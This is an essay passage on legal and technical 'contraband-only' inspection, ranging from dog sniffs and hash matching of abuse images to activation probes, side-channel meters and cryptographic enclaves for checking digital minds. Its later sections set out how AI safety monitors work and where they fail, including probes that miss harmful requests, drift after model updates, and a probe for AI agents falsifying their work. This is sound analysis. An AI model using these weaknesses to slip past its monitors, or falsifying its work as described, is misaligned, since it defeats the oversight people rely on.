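Simmons asks how accurate a test must be to count as contraband-only, and he rejects both answers he finds in *Caballes*. The majority was apparently satisfied if an alert was reliable enough to give officers probable cause. If so, police could point a gun detector at everyone on a street even if four in ten of the people it flagged had no illegal gun. Souter's reasoning seems to require certainty, which no test can provide, since even an officer using the chemical test from *Jacobsen* might make a mistake. Simmons proposes that the share of flags that are correct should meet a standard close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

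That share depends on three numbers. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of forbidden items that the test flags. The false positive rate is *f*, and the base rate, *p*, is the share of all checked cases that really contain a forbidden item. Correct flags then make up *sp* of all checks, and false flags make up *f*(1 − *p*). The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

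Suppose a dog alerts to 90 percent of people carrying drugs and 10 percent of people who aren't. If one person in 20 carries drugs, 1,000 sniffs will produce 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones. Only about a third of the alerts will be correct, even if the dog did fairly well in testing. In *Jacobsen*, by contrast, the Court expected nearly all tests like the one in that case to be positive.

For a digital mind, the forbidden item might be extremely rare. In a hypothetical case, a program checks a billion computations, one in a million of which contains something forbidden. The program detects 99 percent of forbidden items and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent computations. It finds 990 of the 1,000 forbidden items but also flags 999,999 innocent computations, so only about one flag in a thousand is right.

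A better detection rate would hardly help, because finding all 1,000 items would add only ten correct flags. The false positive rate has to fall instead:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 990 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
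| 1 in 100 million | 990 | about 10 | 99% |

As a rule of thumb, half the flags are right when the false positive rate is about equal to the base rate. To meet something like Simmons's standard, the false positive rate would have to be about a hundred times lower than that. The same formula applies to the measured error rates of classifiers used on AI models and of image-matching software.

The billion checks might also be repeated checks on a smaller number of minds. If a program with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent inspected an innocent mind every hour, and its errors were random, that mind would have a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once within six weeks. If the errors came from some lasting feature of a mind, most innocent minds would never be flagged, but a few would be flagged almost every hour.

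These figures also weaken the majority's reply to Souter. The majority could treat the alert and the later search as separate because the trial judge had found the dog reliable enough to justify opening the trunk. A flag that is right one time in a thousand does not come close to establishing probable cause. The check might still not count as a search under *Caballes*, but its operators would need some other reason to look further.

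### Reducing wrongful inspections

Operators could run a second test on everything the first one flags. In the hypothetical case, an equally accurate second test would leave about 980 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, and a third would leave about 970 correct flags and one false one. This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and a second dog would react to legal hemp just as the first did. The red paper in the church is a reason to hide the first result from whoever runs the second test.

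A second test protects people only if officers have to follow its result. Police procedures in New South Wales already say that a dog's indication alone is not reasonable grounds for a search, and that officers must first question and observe the person. Redfern Legal Centre describes what happened to Becca, a 22-year-old traveler, when a dog sat down next to her at a festival in 2017. A male officer handed her over to a female colleague, saying he didn't think Becca had anything on her. The colleague strip-searched her anyway, in a police van with an uncovered windshield and male officers standing outside.

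Operators could also limit the follow-up inspection to the item the program flagged. Officers who open a suitcase see everything in it, but a software inspector might be able to open one process without seeing the rest of the mind. An innocent mind would then lose much less privacy with each false flag, though the number of false flags would stay the same. Some items would be hard to judge in isolation, however, as Gilberto Valle's messages about kidnapping were.

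A third remedy is to cap the number of innocent minds that inspectors may open. If the cap were 100 in a billion checks and inspectors followed up every flag, the false positive rate could be no higher than about one in ten million. Operators who could not achieve that would have to check fewer minds, choose minds more likely to be breaking the rule, or make the program flag only the clearest cases. Simmons sees no constitutional problem with the last option, because missing some contraband only makes a search less efficient. But if the program misses a mind crime, the victim continues to suffer.

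A cap on false alarms also gives up part of the contraband-only argument. Anyone who proposes one accepts that some innocent minds will lose privacy and argues that the number is low enough. That is a reason to call the inspections reasonable, as Judge Thapar did with dog sniffs. Someone other than the operators would also have to count the false alarms. Lammers quotes a police dog handler who testified in a Virginia case that the dog never gave false positives, only alerts that the police had been "unable to verify".

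## Scanning stored files for known illegal images

Technology companies already run something close to a contraband-only check on private data by comparing the files that customers store or send with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Nobody has to look at the files that don't match. Under *Osborne*, states may ban possession of such images even at home, so they are about as close to absolute contraband as anything gets. *The Fourth Amendment and Technological Exceptionalism After Carpenter* (Kassotis, 2019) describes the technique as a binary method that can scan billions of communications in seconds.

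### From a file to a report

The check uses a hash function, a mathematical procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of letters and digits called its hash value. The same file always produces the same hash value, and two different files almost never share one. Kassotis compares the check to a password login. A website stores the hash value of a customer's password, hashes whatever the customer types next time, and opens the account if the two values match. Nobody can work backward from a hash value to the password, so a thief who steals the stored values cannot read the passwords.

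The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) describes how Google uses hashes to look for abuse images:

1. Google trains reviewers on the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. When an employee comes across a suspicious file, a reviewer opens it and decides whether it appears to qualify.
2. If it does, the reviewer labels it by category. Google hashes the file with its own algorithm and adds the hash, but not the image, to its list.
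3. When a customer uploads a file, Google's software hashes it and compares the result with the list.
4. If there is a match, Google sends a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse for such reports. Sometimes a reviewer opens the file first, and sometimes nobody does.

Federal law requires Google to report apparent abuse material, but Google scans for it voluntarily.

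The report of a match contains much more than the match itself. In September 2019, somebody uploaded 156 files to a Google Drive account, and all of them matched the list. Google sent NCMEC every file, along with an internet address that police traced to a couple in Chesapeake, Virginia, who lived with two children aged 8 and 13. Police seized ten devices from the home and found no abuse images on them. The uploader was the couple's 21-year-old son, Nico Lowers, who had moved to North Carolina. Police searched the family's devices even though every match that anyone checked was correct, because a hash match doesn't identify who uploaded the file.

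### Known images, altered copies and new material

An exact hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone can avoid a match by resizing or cropping a listed image. Perceptual hashes solve this problem by giving similar fingerprints to images that look alike. The best-known program of this kind is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can detect slightly altered copies, as the Wisconsin Court of Appeals (2024) noted. Google's method finds "very similar" images as well as exact copies.

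The difference can be put in a formula. Let *h*(*x*) be the fingerprint of a customer's file, *h*(*y*) the fingerprint of a listed image, and *d* the distance between them. The program flags the file if, for some image on the list,

*d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) ≤ *t*

The value of *t* is zero for an exact hash and larger for a perceptual hash. Raising *t* catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

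A classifier scores each file by how closely it resembles the examples the classifier was trained on, instead of comparing the file with a list of known images. It can therefore find images that nobody has reported before. This is a serious advantage because a new image may show a child who is still being abused.

But a classifier is much less narrow. A match to an exact hash means the customer has a copy of a file that a person has judged illegal. A perceptual match means the customer probably has some version of it. A classifier can flag a file that nobody has judged, such as a photograph of a child's rash that a parent took for a doctor. Classifiers that look for grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust online to abuse the child, have to analyze conversations. A friendly message from an uncle might be identical to one from an abuser, so no list of forbidden messages could separate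 them.

Even exact hash matching relies on whoever compiled the list to have classified the images correctly. The Fourth Circuit cited a case in which Facebook reported a match to images that did not meet the federal definition, and an FBI agent opened them without a warrant. If a reviewer mistakenly lists a lawful picture, the program will flag everyone who has a copy, even if it makes no matching errors.

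Courts have sometimes confused these methods. In *State v. Gasper*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in January 2026, Snapchat had used PhotoDNA to flag a 16-second video. The trial judge excluded the evidence partly because two different files can share an MD5 hash, even though a detective had testified that MD5 played no part in flagging the video and that such collisions had occurred only in laboratories with extremely small files. An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the reversal. But the Supreme Court praised PhotoDNA for analyzing files pixel by pixel, which describes an exact hash better than a program designed to overlook small differences.

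### Why US courts rarely ask whether the scan is a search

Although hash matching closely resembles a dog sniff, courts seldom decide these cases under *Caballes*, because companies do the scanning and the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and its agents. In February 2026, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Rauch-Sharak* that Google's scan of a customer's files was a private search, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the court did not think federal statutes made Google a government agent, even if they might encourage companies to scan.

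Courts can therefore leave open whether the scan would be a search if police ran it themselves. Kassotis argues that the scan's binary result should not settle that question. Police have to bring a dog to each car, whereas hashing software checks everybody and costs very little per file. She thinks a technique this cheap makes previously impractical surveillance possible, so courts should assess the loss of privacy afresh instead of relying on an analogy with dogs.

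Most of the litigation is about officers opening flagged files after a scan. In these cases, courts rely on a different part of *Jacobsen* than the discussion of the chemical test. The Supreme Court held that the agent needed no warrant to look again inside the package that Federal Express employees had opened, because there was "a virtual certainty" that it contained nothing else of significance. Under this private-search doctrine, officials may repeat a private party's search, but they generally need a warrant to go further.

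In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered 871 boxes of obscene film to the wrong company. The boxes had explicit descriptions on them, and an employee held a strip of film up to the light but could not make out the pictures. FBI agents went further and watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Court held that this was a new search, because before the screening people could only infer what the films showed.

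An unopened file that matches a hash resembles *Jacobsen* because a private party has examined the whole item, but it also resembles *Walter* because nobody has seen the picture.

### Whether police may open a flagged file

In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that police may open a flagged file without a warrant. Microsoft's program had matched Reddick's files to known abuse images, and the court thought that a detective who opened them merely confirmed what the match had indicated. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), after Google flagged two files in a Gmail account. It reasoned that a hash algorithm, which takes account of every pixel, is more accurate than a person who may misremember a picture after a quick look. If police may re-examine what a Federal Express employee glanced at, the court concluded, they may also re-examine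 what a more accurate program has checked.

The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) require police to get a warrant before opening a customer's file unless somebody at the company has already looked at that file. The Fourth Circuit adopted the same rule in *Lowers* in March 2026. In that case, a Google reviewer and an NCMEC employee had both opened the same 31 of the 156 files. Detective Jennifer Rider in Chesapeake then opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant. Under the court's rule, she could have opened the 31 without one.

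The trial judge in *Lowers* had compared the hash match to a dog's alert and relied on *Caballes*. The Fourth Circuit rejected the comparison because a chemical test or a sniff gives only a yes-or-no answer, while an officer who opens a file sees the picture, which might be lawful and private. It compared a digital file to a sealed envelope, which police may seize with probable cause but need a warrant to open. The court held that the officer's follow-up inspection invaded Lowers's privacy. It did not question the contraband-only rule, and it had no need to decide whether the scan would have invaded his privacy if the government had run it.

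The court also rejected the claim that Google had already viewed the pictures. At most, a reviewer had seen somebody else's copies, and Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Because Lowers could not have objected to a police search of a stranger's files, such a search could not remove his privacy in his own. The government had also offered no evidence that Google's algorithm was reliable. At oral argument, the government's lawyer suggested odds of more than one in 9.2 quintillion but admitted that no expert had provided the figure. Even if the figure was correct, it would not account for mistakes by the people who compiled the list.

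The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the other side in *Gasper*. Nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had watched the flagged video before a state analyst opened it. The court thought it inconsistent to deny Gasper any privacy in a video flagged as abuse material while protecting the details of what it showed. It also suggested that PhotoDNA's reliability might not matter, because the private-search doctrine depends on what the private party searched. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with *Jacobsen*, because an unreliable program cannot make anyone virtually certain of what is in a file.

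*Miller* is most persuasive when the match is exact, a careful reviewer has seen the original and police open nothing else, because an officer is then very unlikely to discover anything lawful. The argument is weaker for perceptual hashes and mostly fails for classifiers, since with a classifier nobody has seen the file before. The courts' disagreement also follows the two readings of *Kyllo*. The Wisconsin court asks whether an officer will learn any protected fact, while the Fourth Circuit treats the file as a closed container that belongs to a particular person.

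Police lose little under the stricter rule. Devin's Digest's *5/26/26* (2026) recounts a May 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling that a hash match can support probable cause for a search warrant even if no officer has viewed the suspect's file. The officers in that case also had filenames that strongly suggested child abuse. But the rule does require a judge to approve the inspection that follows a flag. The judge can ask how often such flags are wrong, which matters most when the forbidden item is very rare.

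The court accepted this argument but still upheld Lowers's conviction and his sentence of 96 months in prison. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, so they may admit evidence that is only weakly linked to an illegal search. Seven months had passed since Rider opened the files. The investigation had stalled at the parents' home until the father, in a voluntary interview, said where his son lived. Lowers then agreed to two interviews, let investigators search his phone and laptop, confessed, and told them where to find a flash drive of abuse images. The court saw no sign that Rider had deliberately evaded the warrant requirement. The third judge, Robert King, agreed with the outcome but would have followed *Reddick* and *Miller*.

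### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

Most companies scan files on their own servers. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would instead check each photograph against a list of known abuse images before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's storage service. The phone would attach an encrypted result to each photograph, and Apple could not read any of the results until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photographs and, if they showed abuse, report the account to NCMEC.

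Apple would have learned nothing about photographs that did not match, or about accounts with only a few matches. This design was closer to a narrow check than the scanning Google does on its own servers. But critics objected that a government might order Apple to add a banned political poster or a picture of a protest to the list, and the same software would then report dissidents. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and would use only hashes that child-protection organizations in at least two countries had supplied.

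These assurances depended on what Apple and the organizations chose to do later, because the software could search for any image. The phone's owner could not have checked the list for other images, such as a political poster, because the one-way hashes that prevent anyone from recovering the abuse images would have concealed those too. A group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that scanning on people's own devices amounts to bulk interception, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

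Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022 (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*). In 2023, Apple said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

### The European Union's rules on scanning messages

EU privacy rules restrict the scanning of private messages, so messaging companies relied on a temporary exemption to look for child abuse. In March 2026, members of parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on April 3. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports.

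In July, the EU adopted a new exemption that lasts until April 3, 2028. Scanning is voluntary, and the exemption does not apply to end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). The exemption lets companies look for grooming as well as abuse images, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

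The permanent rules are still under negotiation. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, the campaigner Breyer (2026) describes a round of talks in late September that ended without a deal. By late November, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages but still disagreed about what companies may look for elsewhere. At least nine governments want to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming. Some other governments and Parliament would allow searches only for known images. Parliament also wants searches to target particular users and require approval in advance. Negotiators were due to meet again on December 8, 2026.

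These positions closely match the three methods. Companies can find known images by matching hashes, but they need classifiers to find new images and grooming. Parliament's position is stricter than the contraband-only rule because it would require a reason to suspect someone even for a search limited to known material. Governments that want broader searches can reply that a list of old images doesn't help a child whose abuse is recent.

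### Data on somebody else's hardware

A digital mind may run on a company's servers, which raises the question of whether it keeps any privacy there. The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Chatrie*. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police obtained a warrant that required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union at the time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters. Google first provided anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

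The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. The Court had accepted similar arguments in the 1970s about bank records and dialed telephone numbers. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority in *Chatrie*, compared Location History to a personal journal, and to the emails and photographs that people regard as their own even when a company stores them. She reasoned that users do not truly share such information with Google, because using a phone in the ordinary way exposes it automatically. Police therefore conducted a search when they acquired it.

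The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the search was reasonable. It left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each of the three stages, and whether the evidence is admissible even if the warrant was invalid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third stages were unconstitutional. The majority did not discuss *Place*, *Jacobsen* or *Caballes*. It therefore remains undecided whether police could make a company run a contraband-only check on all its customers.

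Kagan's reasoning partly supports each side of that question. She thought taking only two hours of data did little to limit the intrusion, because police could choose any two hours from a "virtual panopticon" covering everyone. A program with access to an entire mind has a similar reach, however brief its report. But the data on Chatrie revealed lawful movements, and a defender of narrow checks could argue that a report limited to contraband would reveal nothing lawful.

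If courts extended *Chatrie* to digital minds, a mind would have a strong claim to privacy against the government. A person can turn off Location History, but a hosted mind cannot think without storing its thoughts on the host's machine. The Fourth Circuit also held in *Lowers* that Google's warning that it might scan for illegal content did not defeat a customer's claim to privacy against the police. It compared Google Drive to a hotel room, which housekeepers may enter but police may not search without a warrant. A mind on a government server would have a weaker claim, because the same court had earlier held that an employee lost any expectation of privacy in his internet use when his government employer warned that it would monitor that use.

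Neither *Chatrie* nor *Lowers* would stop a private host from inspecting the mind for its own reasons. A hotel guest who doesn't want housekeepers to see private papers can keep them elsewhere, but a mind would have to move itself to another machine, and the host might not let it. Protection against the host would have to come from a contract or another law. In the EU, for example, privacy rules apply to companies as well as governments.

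The dispute over duplicate files would matter even more for minds that can copy themselves. Suppose a host's employee finds a forbidden process in one copy of a mind, and a program then finds an identical process in another copy. The reasoning in *Miller* would allow an officer to open the second process without a warrant, because somebody had already seen everything in it. Under the reasoning in *Lowers*, the second copy would have its own privacy, which it would keep even after the first copy was inspected.

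## What a narrow check on a computing mind would have to read and report

A drug dog smells air that has already left the bag. A digital mind gives off nothing comparable except side effects such as heat, so a program that checks for more than those has to process the mind's memory or activity, which also contain everything else the mind is thinking. The Supreme Court gave two reasons in *Place*. The first, that a sniff leaves the suitcase shut, does not automatically apply to such a program. The second, that a sniff reveals only whether drugs are present, could still apply if engineers confined the program so tightly that it could release only its verdict.

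Language models show how much information such a program would have access to. Nobody has established that they are digital minds, but researchers have tested checks of this kind on them. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard conditions two different texts almost surely produce different activations. They made billions of comparisons on six models and found no exception. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations, so anyone with the model and a copy of its activations effectively has the text too. The algorithm tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the given activations, then repeats this for each later token.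 *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the remaining problem as how to find the text efficiently, since only one text can be the right answer.

Recorded activations can also be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when recording them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and outputs an answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle may fail to report something that the activations contain. But an inspector with an oracle can still ask about anything, so only restrictions on the program and its output could make the inspection narrow.

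Some checks interfere with the computation they read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after a user's message that tells the model to classify the message. They read the activations at the end of the instruction, then remove the instruction from the model's working memory, so the model replies exactly as it would have without it. Doing this to a digital mind would mean putting a question into its thoughts and then erasing its memory of the question. People disagree about whether a machine is reading a mind when it processes thoughts that nobody reads, but this technique would interfere with the mind either way.

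### Confining the program

Engineers have tools for letting one fact out of a body of data while keeping the rest in. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call the goal "structured transparency". A system has it to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog. They divide the goal into five parts, which for a digital mind would look like this:

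- Input privacy: nobody sees the mind's activity, including whoever runs the program.
- Output privacy: nobody can work backward from the verdict to the mind's other thoughts.
- Input verification: the inspectors can tell that the program checked the real mind and not a cleaned-up copy.
- Output verification: the mind and the inspectors can both confirm that the verdict came from the approved program.
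- Flow governance: nobody can change the program or its list without the consent of those entitled to a say.

These goals are hard to meet together because information usually comes in bundles. A doorman who only needs to know that a customer is old enough also sees the name and address on the driver's license. The traditional solution is to let a trusted third party look at everything and report one fact, but then somebody has to watch the third party. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Bostrom and Shulman's imagined inspector, which forgets what it saw, is one attempt to solve it.

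Cryptography offers ways to avoid relying on a trusted inspector. In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result together without showing one another their data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted, though it needs a lot of computation even for fairly simple tasks. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip designed to keep its contents hidden from the rest of the machine.

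In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel, who worked with Trask on structured transparency, described a case in which somebody robs three banks and police want to know whose phone was near all three. Traditionally, police would collect the records of every nearby cell tower, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for names that appear in all three sets. A protocol published in 2014 gives them only those names. Garfinkel also pointed out that people can see a dog sniffing their bag and hear it bark, so police cannot easily lie about the result. A digital mind might notice nothing during a check, so it would need some other assurance, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that officials are still following an approved procedure without revealing its details.

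With these tools, a confined check might run as follows:

1. Before any inspection, the responsible body fixes the list of forbidden computations and publishes a hash of the program that looks for them.
2. The host's hardware runs that program in an enclave, where it reads the mind's activity.
3. The enclave releases one word, "present" or "absent", with a proof that it ran the program matching the published hash.
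4. The enclave deletes everything else.

The proof would show that the right program ran, but not that the program can distinguish forbidden computations from permitted ones. Similarly, a dog's papers prove which dog the police used without showing whether its alert was correct. Cryptography also can't determine which computations belong on the forbidden list. Trask and colleagues warn that these tools can enforce a bad flow of information as strictly as a good one, and that people must always ask, "ideal for whom?" Secure multiparty computation can divide control among several parties, so a digital mind or its representative could hold one of the keys needed to change the list.

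### The power meter

The least intrusive way to check a computation is to measure it from outside, as the federal agents did with Kyllo's house. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a chip used for AI, and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From the current alone, their detector identified whether the chip was training a model, running a trained one or doing something unrelated to AI, and it was right 97 percent of the time on models that were new to it. Training is recognizable because the chip's power use dips when it repeatedly pauses its heavier calculations to update the model. These changes in power use can be much larger across a whole data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI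 Development* (2025) notes that power use jumped by tens of megawatts at a time during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1.

A meter doesn't read thoughts, but it also doesn't single out anything forbidden, since training and running a model are both usually lawful. A meter on a digital mind might show when it was learning, busy or idle, which are facts about its private life.

US law has a close parallel in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The city of Naperville, Illinois, installed smart meters that recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. Residents sued, saying the data showed when people were home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used. The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one given the government's interests in the program and the limited loss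 of privacy. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the court considered such data at least as rich as the thermal images in *Kyllo*. Trask and colleagues add that detailed readings can reveal which television channel somebody is watching.

A meter could still serve as a narrow check on a computing-power limit if it reported only whether the total exceeded it and the operators kept the raw readings sealed. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who used physical signals like these to recover a model's design and reconstruct what users had typed. An enclave that hides its memory but not its power use might leak in the same way.

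### The exact match

Hash matching would work about as well on files stored by a digital mind as it does on files in Google Drive. If regulators had a list of known pathogen designs, a program could find identical copies with almost no false alarms.

Searching for an exact set of activations would work badly on thoughts in progress. Different texts lead to different activations, so the search would catch a language model only when it was processing one exact text. The activations for each word also depend on everything before it, so the same sentence in a different conversation would not match. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that even an ordinary typo causes a large change in the activations at the misspelled word, though the effect fades quickly over the following words. A digital mind built in a similar way could think the same forbidden thought twice without producing a match.

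Operators could accept near matches, as with perceptual hashes, though this would cause more false alarms. But no list of past cases could describe the next mind crime, because each victim would be a new being with experiences of its own. A program has to generalize from examples to find new cases.

### The trained classifier

An activation probe is a small classifier that does this. In its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

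*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Here the *x* values are the activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The probe flags anything whose score *s* is above a chosen threshold. Like a drug dog, it learns from examples, without a written definition of what it should detect.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Security experts labeled many of the examples. The harmless ones included everyday coding questions and "hard negatives", such as a student asking how a famous data breach happened. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short texts but also tested them on very long ones, where a request might be buried among several software projects. The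 table compares a simple probe that averages its score over the whole text with the one they selected, which looks for the most suspicious short passage.

| Test | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Harmless long conversations about security wrongly flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% |
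| Very long harmless texts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long texts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% |

The simple probe missed almost everything in very long texts because averaging diluted the signal. The selected probe did much better there, but it wrongly flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues intended something like this, because they chose a threshold that counted a false alarm on everyday traffic as 25 times worse than one on a hard negative, such as a harmless security question. That is sensible for a commercial service, but it means a false flag suggests that the user was probably asking about security. The check then reveals something lawful, as Simmons's imaginary drug detector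 did.

Anthropic's researchers achieved lower error rates with a probe for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. When set to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attempts. But it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate classifier that read the text.

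They then combined a probe with a second classifier and ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. The second classifier therefore examined roughly 110 exchanges for every one the system would have refused. If only one exchange in a million were forbidden, at most one in 500 of those refusals would be correct.

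Probes often score well on summary measures but miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. A common summary measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, but the probe caught only 56.8 percent of cases at a 2 percent false positive rate and 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on artificial examples of conversations that might lead to serious harm and tested them on other data, including real medical and mental health material. At a 1 percent false positive rate, their best probe caught 43 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language model that read the text itself. They concluded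 that neither probes nor most of the alternatives they tested should be used alone where false alarms directly affect people.

Some probes learn the wrong thing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were more than 98 percent accurate on familiar kinds of data, but similar probes recognized only 0 to 43 percent of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. To find out why, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the new questions, but usually stopped when the researchers also changed the phrasing. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, much as a drug dog can alert to legal hemp.

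David and Fomin's instruction makes probes somewhat better on unfamiliar data. They used 13 collections of text and three families of models, training probes on some collections and testing them on one they had left out. The instruction raised the AUROC by up to about four percentage points. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, helped about as much as asking whether the messages were malicious. Evidently, asking the model to classify messages makes it easier to read, whatever the classes are called.

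A probe can also go wrong because the mind it reads has changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then updated the language models the probes read. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. Resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts brought the share back down. A digital mind that learns would keep changing, so its inspectors might have to reset the threshold repeatedly, using a set of harmless test thoughts.

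Companies can reduce false alarms but do not always aim for the fewest possible. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update to a system that switches users to a less capable model when they ask about certain biology topics. The update, meant mainly to help people with everyday questions about things like symptoms and lab results, reduced these switches by about 85 percent in testing. For the cybersecurity safeguards of a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and said the safeguards would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. Those users get a refusal or a weaker answer. An innocent mind flagged by a narrow check might face a full inspection, so the check's operators could not choose a wider margin as easily.

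All these classifiers had examples to learn from. Police train drug dogs with real drugs, and security experts can write a sample request for help with a cyberattack without carrying one out. To train a probe for mind crime, researchers would need recordings of minds in which a conscious being was suffering, and they might have to commit the crime to get them. They could use imitations that feel nothing, but the probe might then learn to detect features of the imitations instead of suffering.

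### How much a verdict can reveal

Even a perfect classifier would tell its operators something about every mind it checked. Information theory measures how much, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result that has probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so an unlikely result tells people more than an expected one. If a share *q* of all cases is flagged, a verdict carries on average

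*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits.

The most that one verdict can reveal, on average, about anything in the mind depends on how often the program flags a case. If it flags one case in a million, the limit is about 0.00002 bits. If it flags 5.5 percent, as Anthropic's probe did when it selected exchanges for a closer look, the limit is about 0.31 bits, more than 10,000 times as much. The operators of a two-stage system should therefore keep the first stage's selections sealed too.

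The average doesn't show how much the two verdicts differ in the information they carry. When a check flags one case in a million, "present" carries about 20 bits, enough to single out one mind among a million, while "absent" carries almost none.

The formula also doesn't account for the subject of the question. A program that flagged the one mind in a million that was planning to leave its employer would reveal as few bits as one that flagged torture. This example supports the Supreme Court's refusal to let the quantity of information decide what counts as a search. A low bit count limits how much the operators can learn, but only the list can ensure that what they learn is about something forbidden.

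Limiting each check to a one-word verdict gives little protection if the operators can choose new questions. Suppose they want to know which of about a million people a mind trusts most. They can give each person a number written as 20 binary digits, then run 20 checks, each testing whether a different digit of the most trusted person's number is 1. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so together they identify the person. Apple's critics had a similar worry about who could add images to its list.

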